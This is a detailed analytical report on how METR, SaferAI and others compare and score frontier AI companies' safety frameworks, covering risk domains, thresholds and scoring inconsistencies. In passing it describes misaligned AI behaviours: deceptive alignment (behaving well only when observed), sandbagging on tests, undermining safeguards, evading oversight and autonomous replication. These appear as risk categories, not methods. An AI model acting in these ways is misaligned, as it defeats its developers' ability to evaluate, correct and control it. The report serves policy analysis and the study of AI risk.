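# How outside analysts judge the risks that frontier AI safety frameworks cover

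## What a frontier safety framework is and what reviewers judge in it

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which a developer of highly capable AI models explains how it identifies and tests for severe risks from those models, and what it will do to limit them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover a few risk domains, which are classes of harm such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, and set one or more capability thresholds for each. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

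Outside researchers have compared and scored these frameworks and graded the companies behind them. Much of their criticism concerns which risk domains a framework lists, why it omits other dangers, and whether the developer has any way to notice dangers that nobody has listed yet.

### How a threshold works

The second version of OpenAI's framework, for example, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI starts from a threat model, an account of the specific ways in which a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, which an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. A model reaches the lower threshold, High, when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it measures the help against what such a person could do with unlimited access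 to the tools of 2021. A model reaches the upper threshold, Critical, when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when, connected to the right equipment, it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention.

Developers run evaluations to find out how close a model is to a threshold. METR describes several kinds. In some, biologists help write long questions, and testers compare the model's answers with those of experts. In uplift trials, researchers measure how much novices benefit from access to the model. Developers also say they try to draw out a model's full abilities, since a threshold is of little use if the test underestimates the model. OpenAI concluded from its own tests that, before it added mitigations, one of its earlier agents, deep research, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create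 known biological threats.

Once a model reaches High, OpenAI may not deploy it without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have appropriate security controls while development continues. Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. The framework is clear about when safeguards are required, but OpenAI judges whether they are sufficient.

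Some thresholds measure how reliably a model refuses requests. xAI's rule for biology and chemistry, for example, is that a model must answer fewer than one in twenty restricted queries on an internal benchmark. OpenAI's High threshold instead concerns what a model could do for someone if it did not refuse.

All of this depends on the developer having named the domain. A risk not named in the framework usually has no threshold, so no test result can trigger a requirement under the framework to add a safeguard or delay a release. Some domains have a halfway status. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", areas where it thinks work is necessary now but which do not meet its criteria for full tracking, and it sets no High or Critical level for them. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic similarly promised continuing assessment and testing for cyber operations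 but left thresholds and safeguards to a future version. Reviewers judging coverage therefore have to check both whether a domain appears in the framework and how far the developer has committed itself to act on it.

Leaving a risk out of a framework doesn't prove that a developer neglects it, because the developer may well test for it and report the result when it releases a model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, treat such reports as records of what a company did at one moment, and frameworks as formal commitments about what it will keep doing. For an unlisted risk, outsiders have no advance statement of which test result would change the company's plans.

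### From the first policies to twelve frameworks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year, as one of its executives recalled in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

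Only a few companies had safety frameworks before the AI Seoul Summit, where the British and South Korean governments announced on 21 May 2024 that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments are voluntary, and their text is available in AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. It also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how it chose them, and describe how it would keep risks below them. If mitigations could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

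The commitments do not list the risk domains a framework must cover. Each company chose its own, which is one reason reviewers have so much to compare. The signatories did commit to red-teaming, or adversarial testing, for "severe and novel threats", a phrase relevant to the later argument about unlisted risks.

Four more companies joined in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, as MLex (2025) reported. Of the twenty signatories, twelve had published frameworks by that December:

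- Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind and Magic
- Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI

According to METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two are harder to classify. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, and neither had published a framework.

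The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek, and recommended that Mistral publish a full one. Comparisons of frameworks leave out companies that haven't published one, so a company with a low score may have disclosed more than a competitor with no score.

Frameworks also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Five of them belong to the 3.x series, which began in February 2026. Any reviewer's findings apply to the version they read. Stelling and colleagues, for example, scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Each revision also matters more now because rules in the EU and California refer to frameworks.

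### The risk domains

The most common domains concern misuse, where a person means to do harm and the model makes it easier. The CBRN domain covers the risk that a model will help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon when they otherwise could not. Cyberattack, or cyberoffence, covers the use of a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software or to automate whole attacks, for example on power or water systems. Harmful manipulation, called persuasion in earlier frameworks, is the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour at scale in harmful ways. The usual example is election interference.

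Other domains cover harm that can occur without a malicious user. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A misaligned model might behave well when observed and pursue its own aims otherwise, which is called deceptive alignment. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur without the other. Engineers can retrain or switch off a misaligned model while they still control it, and people could also lose control through carelessness, for instance by giving a system powers they cannot take back.

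The difference between misuse and misalignment affects what a developer has to test. For misuse, the developer tests how much the model adds to a person's abilities. For misalignment, Google DeepMind's illustrative first level is reached when a model understands its own situation, and can evade basic oversight, well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. The developer then has to act because it cannot rule out a danger, which is harder to establish by experiment than an improvement in a novice's score.

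Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers, fits neither group neatly. Anthropic's version 2.2 set one threshold at the point where a model could fully automate the job of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Amazon worries that such a system would speed the arrival of models with dangerous weapons or hacking abilities. Google DeepMind describes the risk in terms of misuse, while the EU's code of practice for AI developers places the autonomous creation or improvement of AI models under loss of control. Autonomous replication, the ability of a model to copy itself and pay its own running costs, is also hard to classify. Magic's threshold describes a model that does this when someone prompts it to, while OpenAI's definition also includes a model that does it on its own initiative.

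These labels affect the reviewers' results. Stelling and colleagues give autonomous AI research as an example of a loss-of-control risk, while METR lists it as a separate domain and puts loss of control among the additional threats. A framework that mentions autonomous AI research but not misalignment could therefore appear to cover loss of control under Stelling and colleagues' scheme but not under METR's.

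### Three questions about a list

The simplest question for a reviewer is which known risks a framework covers. To answer it, the reviewer needs a prior list of the risks a framework should cover, and the answer is only as good as that list. The reviewer must also decide how much credit to give a framework that mentions a risk without setting a threshold for it, as Anthropic's framework earlier did with cyber operations.

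Reviewers then ask why the developer excluded other risks. A short list can be defensible, since a company may believe that its models are too weak in some field to matter, that no one can yet measure the relevant ability, or that another policy handles the risk better. But outsiders can dispute these reasons only if the company states them. Some developers publish inclusion criteria, the tests that a risk must pass to enter the framework, so reviewers can check whether the excluded risks fail them.

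Reviewers also judge whether the developer looks for risks that nobody has listed. Older industries learned of many of their risks from accidents. Stelling and colleagues argue that frontier AI developers may not be able to learn this way, because some of the harms could be irreversible or global and because AI abilities can improve quickly and unpredictably. On this view, even a list that is complete when published needs a procedure for adding to it, which might be open-ended testing by people whose instructions do not limit them to biology or hacking.

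A developer can do well on one question and badly on another. It might cover five risk domains without explaining why it left out others, or cover only two and argue carefully for leaving out the rest. It might also cover five and justify its exclusions, but still have no way to discover another domain it should cover.

### Describing, scoring and judging

Some reviewers describe what the frameworks contain, some score the text against a standard, and others judge the company, using its framework as one piece of evidence among many. Much of the apparent disagreement between reviewers comes from these differences in what they are doing.

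METR compares the frameworks by quoting the relevant passages side by side and recording which elements each document includes. It does not score them, and it says that indexing a document is not an endorsement. METR proposed the idea behind the frameworks. It relies on donations, refuses them from employees of frontier AI companies, and says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses substantial free access to their models. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments, and has reviewed risk reports by Anthropic, one of the developers in its comparison.

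At SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, Stelling and her co-authors scored the text of each of the twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They took the text at face value, and they concede that this gives too low a score to a company with careful internal practices but a thin document, and too high a score to one that writes good promises and breaks them. Their example of a broken promise is xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results.

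SaferAI's ties are only partly public. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third in their scores. According to a grant page on the funding site Manifund, SaferAI's advisers include a former Microsoft executive, and SaferAI could not publish a detailed list of its funders, saying only that they came from the wider AI safety field.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, judges companies as a whole. For its 2026 Index, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, one of which was frameworks. Their evidence included model tests, news reports and a survey of the companies. Judging companies rather than only their frameworks can reverse a ranking. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta's framework slightly above Google DeepMind's, 21% to 20%, because Meta wrote more explicit commitments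 on certain points. The institute's Index rated Google DeepMind higher, as did AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that scores companies' safety work more broadly.

The reviewers are not fully independent of one another. For the part of its Index that covers frameworks, the Future of Life Institute took its indicators from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel did the grading. If both reviewers judge a framework to be weak, their agreement is less convincing than two independent findings would be.

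The Future of Life Institute says in its *Finances* that it does not accept donations from Big Tech. Elon Musk, who later founded xAI, funded its first programme of research grants, and the programmer Vitalik Buterin made a large unconditional gift in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, was an early investor in DeepMind, according to Fortune (2020). The Index grades both xAI and Google DeepMind.

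## METR's comparison of the risks that twelve frameworks share

METR has published four editions of its comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In the first, from August 2024, METR compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentioned one from Magic, a company that builds coding models, only in a footnote. The second, from that November, covered the same three companies and quoted Anthropic's newly rewritten policy. The third and fourth, from March and December 2025, both covered the same twelve companies. In autumn 2026, METR's list of publications showed no later edition.

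### How METR compares the frameworks

METR lists components that a framework might contain, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and conditions for halting development. For each component, it quotes what the developers wrote, so a reader can compare, for example, Amazon's definition of a dangerous hacking ability with Microsoft's. The section on thresholds is divided by threat, and METR briefly explains why each threat matters and how developers test for it.

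When a passage doesn't fit the headings, METR adds a sentence to explain it. Meta, for example, mentions automated AI research only as something that could strengthen a model's other abilities and that its testers should allow for. METR quotes the passage and notes that Meta does not treat automated AI research as a threat in itself.

METR took its headings from the first three frameworks it compared, those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When it expanded the comparison in March 2025, it checked whether nine more frameworks had the same components. That is a sensible way to test whether a pattern holds, but a risk that only later frameworks name may not get a heading. For instance, Cohere and Nvidia both name unlawful discrimination, which has no heading, while METR discusses harmful manipulation as a threat even though only two frameworks named it by December 2025. METR probably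 treats the two risks differently because it is writing about severe risks. It says that Cohere and Nvidia emphasise risks in particular fields of use as well as catastrophic ones.

In the December edition, METR also quotes the EU's code of practice and SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, alongside the frameworks. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by size, as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The EU code names harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must consider. Readers can see where a company's list is shorter than a regulator's, but METR warns against reading too much into such a gap, since the company may be outside the rule's scope, may have a separate compliance document, or may have written something that METR overlooked.

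### Which frameworks name which risks

The table below lists the threats METR recorded for each framework in December 2025, with some of the companies' labels simplified. The last column shows whether the framework has capability thresholds for at least one risk.

| Company | Threats covered | Any capability thresholds? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Yes |
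| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes |
| Magic | Cyberoffence; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Yes |
| Naver | Loss of control; misuse, with biochemical weapons as an example | No |
| Meta | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
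| G42 | Biological threats; offensive cybersecurity | Yes |
| Cohere | Malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation; harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination and insecure code | No |
| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research | Yes |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; offensive cyber operations; automated AI research | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control | Yes |
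| Nvidia | Cyberoffence; CBRN weapons; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale | No |

Eleven of the twelve frameworks include biological or chemical weapons (all except Cohere's), and eleven include cyberattack (all except Naver's). Six include automated AI research. Four include loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication; that becomes five if Microsoft's "advanced autonomy" belongs in that group. Only Google DeepMind's and Nvidia's frameworks include manipulation.

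Several of these entries are open to argument, and Naver's is the vaguest. Naver (2024) divided AI harms into two broad classes, loss of control and misuse. METR's example of misuse is biochemical weapons, so those count as covered and cyberattack doesn't, though a class as broad as misuse would presumably include both. A generous reader could credit Naver with cyberattack, which would bring the cyberattack total to twelve, and a strict one could credit it with no particular weapon. The entry is also out of date, since Naver replaced this text with *AI Safety Framework 2.0* in July 2026.

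Cohere counts towards the cyber total, which would otherwise be ten, only because it lists malware among the malicious uses of its models. Its framework has a different purpose from most of the others. Cohere sells models to businesses, often for use on the customer's own computers, and much of the framework concerns protecting those models and the customer's information from unauthorised access (Cohere, 2025). A model that writes malware for a criminal is a cyber risk, but Cohere, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, does not define a level of hacking ability that would make a model too dangerous to release.

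Anthropic's cyber entry is doubtful for another reason. In March 2025 METR left cyber operations out of Anthropic's row because Anthropic had promised only to keep assessing them. By December METR had included them, and the cyber total had risen from ten to eleven, although Anthropic had added no new threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, also counts generously. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member's framework identifies advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

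Microsoft's thresholds for "advanced autonomy" describe useful work, although the name suggests loss of control. A model reaches the High level if it can complete general tasks that would take a person several days, or do the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It reaches Critical if it can run the whole process of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Neither level includes a model copying itself, deceiving its developer or resisting being switched off. METR quotes these thresholds under automated AI research, where they fit better, so four is a fairer total than five for the loss-of-control group.

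OpenAI could also have been a fifth. The model autonomy domain in its first framework covered a model that could survive and replicate "in the wild". Its second framework moved autonomous replication to the Research Categories, which have no High or Critical level.

The eleven frameworks counted as covering weapons also differ in which weapons they list. All eleven cover biological weapons, and nine also cover chemical weapons. Magic's and G42's list only biological weapons. Only six cover radiological and nuclear weapons: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

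### Named risks without thresholds

In its December conclusion, METR writes that "nearly every" framework describes capability thresholds, though its own count is nine of twelve. Between them, the other three (Naver, Cohere and Nvidia) still name weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation as risks. A company can therefore be counted as covering a risk without saying what a model would have to do before the company acted.

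Removing these three frameworks, and Anthropic's cyber entry, from the count gives an upper limit on how many frameworks have a threshold in each domain. The actual number may be lower, because a framework with thresholds for some risks may lack one for another.

| Risk domain | Frameworks that name it | Most that could have a threshold for it |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 | 9 |
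| Cyberattack | 11 | 8 |
| Automated AI research | 6 | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous replication | 4 | 3 |
| Harmful manipulation | 2 | 1 |

Fewer developers name automated AI research as a risk, but all of those that do have set at least one threshold for it. Google DeepMind has set the only threshold for manipulation.

Even when two developers both have a threshold for a risk, they may have committed to act at very different points. Amazon's threshold for automated AI research is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models. Google DeepMind's first level, in the version METR quoted in March 2025, comes much earlier. It is reached when AI has substantially sped up progress in the field compared with 2020–2024, for example by doubling its pace.

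Anthropic defines its higher threshold numerically, by growth in effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew about 35-fold a year on average between early 2018 and early 2024. A model crosses the threshold if it can cause two years of such growth in one year, or roughly 1,000-fold (35 × 35). A coverage table gives all three companies the same entry.

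The cyber thresholds differ in subject as well as level. Magic describes a model that makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to break critical infrastructure or find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. Magic also describes a talented computer science undergraduate who, with three months and $1 million of computing power, has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Meta includes large-scale fraud in its cyber domain and gives the example of a model that runs a long confidence trick, from the first friendly message to the transfer of money. The cyber thresholds that METR quotes from the other companies don't mention fraud. If fraud had its own row in a coverage table, Meta's framework would look broader than its two domains suggest.

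For these reasons, the quoted passages in *Common Elements* are more useful than the totals. Readers need to see the definition to know whether a company has promised to do anything about cyberattack, and METR makes that easy by quoting it.

### The common threats and the rest

In the 2024 editions, METR named four threats for which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all gave example tests: biological weapons, cyberattack, automated AI research and autonomous replication. In March 2025, it called the first three the most common and put autonomous replication, persuasion and deceptive alignment in a second group, which only some frameworks evaluate. METR kept this division in December.

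Autonomous replication moved in METR's comparison because most of the newly included companies didn't name it and the original three were losing interest in it. Under the version of Anthropic's framework that METR quoted in August 2024, a model would need stronger safeguards if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to surviving and gathering resources on its own. That October, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which leads to more testing but not automatically to stronger safeguards. Anthropic said it now thought replication at the levels it had first considered would not require them. Google DeepMind's early framework had an autonomy domain, with a level for a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. By March 2025, METR had replaced that domain with deceptive alignment in its list for Google DeepMind. After OpenAI revised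 its framework, Magic's was the only one of the twelve that covered autonomous replication as a separate threat.

METR uses "most common" for risks that differ widely in how many frameworks cover them. Almost every framework covers weapons and cyberattack, but only six of the twelve cover automated AI research. That count is closer to the four for the loss-of-control group than to the eleven for cyberattack. If METR had treated loss of control, misalignment and autonomous replication as one domain in March 2025, it would have found five frameworks that named it, one fewer than for automated AI research.

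A total can also stay the same while the companies counted in it change. Two frameworks named manipulation in March 2025 and two in December, but Nvidia was the only company in both totals. Between those dates, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation. Developers have revised their frameworks again since December 2025.

### Why the lists are so similar

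Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons and cyberattack. This agreement is stronger evidence that both risks belong on the list if the companies reached their conclusions separately.

The companies may have looked at the same evidence, which gave any company writing a framework in early 2025 good reason to include biology. METR's summary of the research on biology changed between editions. In August 2024, METR wrote that current models could give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon, but were not substantially more helpful than a search engine. By November it had removed the comparison with search engines and added that two new OpenAI models had reached the company's "medium" risk level, because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. By March 2025 it had added OpenAI's warning about novices.

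But the first three developers had already included biology while METR was still writing that models offered little help beyond a search engine. They based that choice on a forecast about later models. Google DeepMind, for example, called its analyses preliminary and said it picked the domains where future models seemed most likely to pose risks. The forecast about biology has held up well so far. Still, a shared forecast is weaker evidence than separate measurements by each company, especially if the later companies adopted the forecast from the earlier ones.

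Some of them evidently borrowed wording. Google DeepMind's early framework describes a model that could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline at a fraction of human labor costs", and Microsoft's later Critical threshold uses the same words. Microsoft's cyber threshold and Anthropic's policy both use the phrase "discovering novel zero-day exploit chains" and then mention complex malware. The borrowing shows that the frameworks were not written independently. A company can still study a risk carefully and then have good reason to use a competitor's definition, since common definitions make tests easier to compare.

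The companies also had some of the same advisers. METR, which first proposed such frameworks, says in *Featured Research* that it has advised developers on writing them. It also offers draft frameworks and help to any laboratory considering one, according to its index of published policies. SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The Frontier Model Forum also gives its members a place to agree on common practices.

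METR's comparison has become a source for new frameworks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the point of view of an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and secondly on *Common Elements*. A company that follows the example may adopt a list of risks partly because earlier companies had adopted it. In a later edition of *Common Elements*, that company would count as one more that agreed. METR says that the comparison is descriptive and does not give its recommendations, and that the example is not necessarily its idea of a good framework, but a busy policy team may still use them as templates.

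So eleven frameworks shouldn't count as eleven separate judgements, and *Common Elements* doesn't show how many they should count as. It also can't show whether a risk that few companies name is minor or neglected. Developers have arguments for keeping their lists of risks narrow, and METR quotes the lists without assessing those arguments.

The frameworks' disagreements may be more informative than their agreement, because companies copying one another can't explain them. Meta mentioned automated AI research in its framework but chose not to make it a domain, while six other companies chose to. OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about manipulation within nine months. In each case at least one company must have departed from its competitors' practice, and outsiders can ask it why.

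## SaferAI's scores for coverage and for the reasons behind exclusions

METR quotes the developers' lists of risks but doesn't grade them, while SaferAI does. Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve frameworks on how fully each one covers the known risks and how well the developer justifies leaving any out. The median score was 25% for coverage and 10% for justification. The median for justification is well supported, but several of the individual scores are hard to reconcile with SaferAI's own scoring rules.

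### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI divides its 65 criteria into four dimensions: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. Within a dimension, the reviewers gave more weight to the criteria they thought more important.

Each criterion has a short checklist, and the reviewers choose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A framework that never mentions the matter gets 0%. One with sparse, undeveloped details gets 25%, and one with decent information but important gaps gets 50%. The lowest scores are closer together because the reviewers wanted to distinguish frameworks that never mention the matter from those that mention it in passing. They score a firm promise ("we will") higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

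SaferAI's criteria come from a 2025 paper by its founder, Siméon Campos, and colleagues. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* draws on practices from aviation, nuclear power and banking, as well as newer ones from AI. A company first identifies the risks, since it can't set a limit for a risk it hasn't considered. It then decides how much risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. SaferAI's example is a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. Finally, the company chooses measurable signs of danger, such as a model's score on a test, and sets a standard that its safeguards must meet when each sign appears.

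Stelling and colleagues call this benchmark aspirational and say it does not describe what AI companies currently do or could easily do. A low score therefore shows how far a framework is from the standards of a mature industry. To show what is possible now, they also calculate a "peer ceiling", the total a company would get if it matched the best score among the twelve companies on each criterion. The ceiling is 51% overall, compared with 34% for the highest-scoring company, Anthropic.

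Aviation and nuclear power can supply the principle that a company should identify its risks, but not a list of AI risks. For the list, SaferAI refers to three surveys of AI risks, published between 2022 and 2024, and narrows them to four suggested domains: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research or other loss-of-control risks. The reviewers chose these four, and three of the benchmark's six authors (Campos, Henry Papadatos and Malcolm Murray) also worked on the scoring. A reader who thinks the list should be longer or shorter has no reason to accept the coverage scores as they are.

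### The results for risk identification

The risk identification dimension has three parts. Classifying known risks, which includes coverage and the justification of exclusions, counts for 40%. Risk modelling, or setting out step by step how a model could lead to harm, counts for another 40%. The search for unknown risks counts for the remaining 20%, and no company scored above 10% on it.

Scores for the whole dimension range from 7% to 32%, with a median of 16%. A company that adopted every best practice would score 47%.

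The table gives each company's scores, with totals taken from the paper's main text. The first column of figures is a separate count of how many of SaferAI's four suggested domains each framework names, based on METR's entries from December 2025. In this count, a framework that names only biological weapons gets credit for CBRN, and one that names either automated AI research or loss of control gets credit for the fourth domain.

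| Company | Suggested domains named (of 4) | Known risks covered | Exclusions justified | Risk identification | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3 | 75% | 50% | 32% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 75% | 10% | 22% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 3 | 50% | 25% | 26% | 34% |
| xAI | 3 | 50% | 0% | 22% | 16% |
| Magic | 3 | 50% | 0% | 12% | 11% |
| G42 | 2 | 25% | 25% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 2 | 25% | 10% | 23% | 21% |
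| Nvidia | 3 | 25% | 10% | 14% | 16% |
| Microsoft | 3 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 3 | 25% | 0% | 11% | 18% |
| Naver | 2 | 25% | 0% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 1 | 10% | 10% | 7% | 8% |

OpenAI's row shows how the scores combine. Coverage and justification count equally, so OpenAI's 75% and 50% average to 62.5%, which the paper rounds to 63%. This average has a weight of 40% in the score for risk identification, so it adds 25 points. OpenAI's 18% for risk modelling has the same weight and adds about 7 points, while its 0% for unknown risks adds nothing, for a total of 32%. Risk identification counts for a quarter of the overall score, so it contributes 8 of OpenAI's 33 points.

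No company scored higher than OpenAI on coverage or on its reasons for excluding risks, so neither accounts for any of the gap between OpenAI's score and the 47% ceiling. About 12 points of that gap come from risk modelling and another 2 from the search for unknown risks.

The headline ranking depends little on coverage, which makes up 5% of the total score (half of 40% of a quarter). Raising a framework's coverage score from 0% to 100% would add five points to its overall score. Magic has the same coverage score as Anthropic but less than a third of Anthropic's overall score, mainly because Magic wrote much less about safeguards and governance. Meta ranks fourth overall but ties for seventh on the classification of known risks.

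Meta does better on risk identification as a whole because of its risk modelling, where it scored 41%, the highest of the twelve companies. It names the outcomes it wants to prevent and describes a scenario for each. In one, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network and steals a company's intellectual property, without human help and for much less than such a service costs on the black market. xAI came second with 31%, partly because it sets out five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon and identifies the critical ones. These scenarios help explain why a company included a risk but not why it left another out, and neither company scored above 10% for explaining its exclusions.

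### Why OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere got different scores

To score well on coverage, a framework must include the main risks in the research literature and divide loss of control into more specific dangers. SaferAI gives extra credit for citing the surveys or research behind the list of risks. A framework that omits some of the main risks can still meet the standard if it scores above 50% for justifying those exclusions.

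A company can score well on justification in two ways. It can include all of the suggested risks and divide loss of control into narrower risks, which leaves no major exclusions to justify. Or it can support each exclusion with research, a transparent account of its own threat modelling, or the agreement of named outside experts. A company also gets credit for naming risks it might add later and stating the conditions for adding them.

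OpenAI scores high on coverage largely because it describes loss of control in detail. The company distinguishes long-range autonomy, autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on tests. On justification, the reviewers credit OpenAI with publishing the criteria a risk must meet before the company tracks it, but mark it down for not explaining why the risks it excluded fail those criteria.

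The reviewers gave Amazon's framework 25% for coverage because it leaves out persuasion and loss of control, among other risks. They gave it 0% for justification because they found no explanation for the omissions.

Cohere did explain some of its exclusions. It excluded radiological and nuclear risks, along with autonomy and self-replication, because it said studies of their likelihood lack mature methods and often lack clear threat models. SaferAI gave this justification 10%, objecting that Cohere doesn't show how it reached the decision or what would change it.

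That is a fair objection to a one-sentence dismissal, but Cohere also got 75%, the highest score of any company, for setting priorities among risks. It rates the likelihood and severity of potential harms from low to very high, and the reviewers praise it for describing specifically how it decides which risks to focus on. They evidently think that Cohere has an unusually clear method for choosing risks, which the two 10% scores don't reflect, but that it didn't show how the method led to these exclusions.

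### Do the scores follow SaferAI's rules?

Seven frameworks name three of the four suggested domains, and their coverage scores range from 25% to 75%. Meta, G42 and Naver name only two but score the same as Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which name three. Some variation is legitimate because SaferAI doesn't simply count domains. Magic names autonomous replication separately from automated AI research, which could explain why it scored higher than Amazon. But Anthropic scored twice as high as Amazon, although both cover CBRN weapons, cyberattack and automated AI research. Amazon even has a threshold for cyberattack, while Anthropic had only promised to keep testing.

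Amazon's coverage score may be low partly because of a mistake. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with covering CBRN weapons but then list nuclear and radiological risks among its omissions, although Amazon's framework names both. They also count loss of control as missing, although they treat automated AI research, which Amazon covers, as an example of it. If Amazon had received the same 50% for coverage as Anthropic, its score for risk identification would have risen from 11% to 16%, the median.

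SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% for justification, which is the hardest score to defend. DeepMind is the only company that covers all four suggested domains, and the reviewers praise it for breaking loss of control down further with its levels for instrumental reasoning (a model's ability to work out steps, such as evading oversight, that would serve its own aims). On a plain reading of SaferAI's rules, that is enough for a high justification score.

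DeepMind's justification score affects its ranking. With 100% for justification, it would score about 40% for risk identification instead of 22%, and would overtake OpenAI for first place in that category. Its overall score would rise by 4.5 points, moving it from fifth place to roughly level with G42 in third. Even 50% for justification, which is what OpenAI received, would put DeepMind ahead of Meta. Meta's one-point lead over DeepMind is among the more surprising results in the paper.

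The reviewers may have thought that DeepMind divided loss of control too narrowly, since it has no separate category for dangers such as autonomous replication. That could justify withholding full marks, but hardly a score of 10%, which SaferAI reserves for a minimal reference. The score may instead date from the previous version of DeepMind's framework, which did not cover manipulation. The reviewers say they rescored the affected criteria when a company updated its framework, but they did not update everything. Their summary still praises DeepMind for naming three councils that oversee its decisions, although another table in the paper shows that the new version removed those names.

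OpenAI and DeepMind have the same coverage score for different lists of risks. OpenAI's list leaves out persuasion and includes nuclear and radiological weapons only as Research Categories, which have no thresholds. The loss-of-control risks that SaferAI credited OpenAI for detailing are also Research Categories, though SaferAI wrongly calls them "tracked subcategories" in one place. DeepMind, by contrast, has at least illustrative levels for instrumental reasoning. SaferAI's rule for excusing omissions doesn't explain the equal scores either, because it requires a justification score above 50% and OpenAI got exactly 50%.

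Companies that publish tests for including a risk also received very different scores for justification. OpenAI got 50% and Meta 10%, though the reviewers criticize both for not explaining why the excluded risks fail their tests. OpenAI deserves some of that lead because it also names risks that it is studying and might track later, which earns credit under SaferAI's rules. But a score five times Meta's is a lot of extra credit for that difference.

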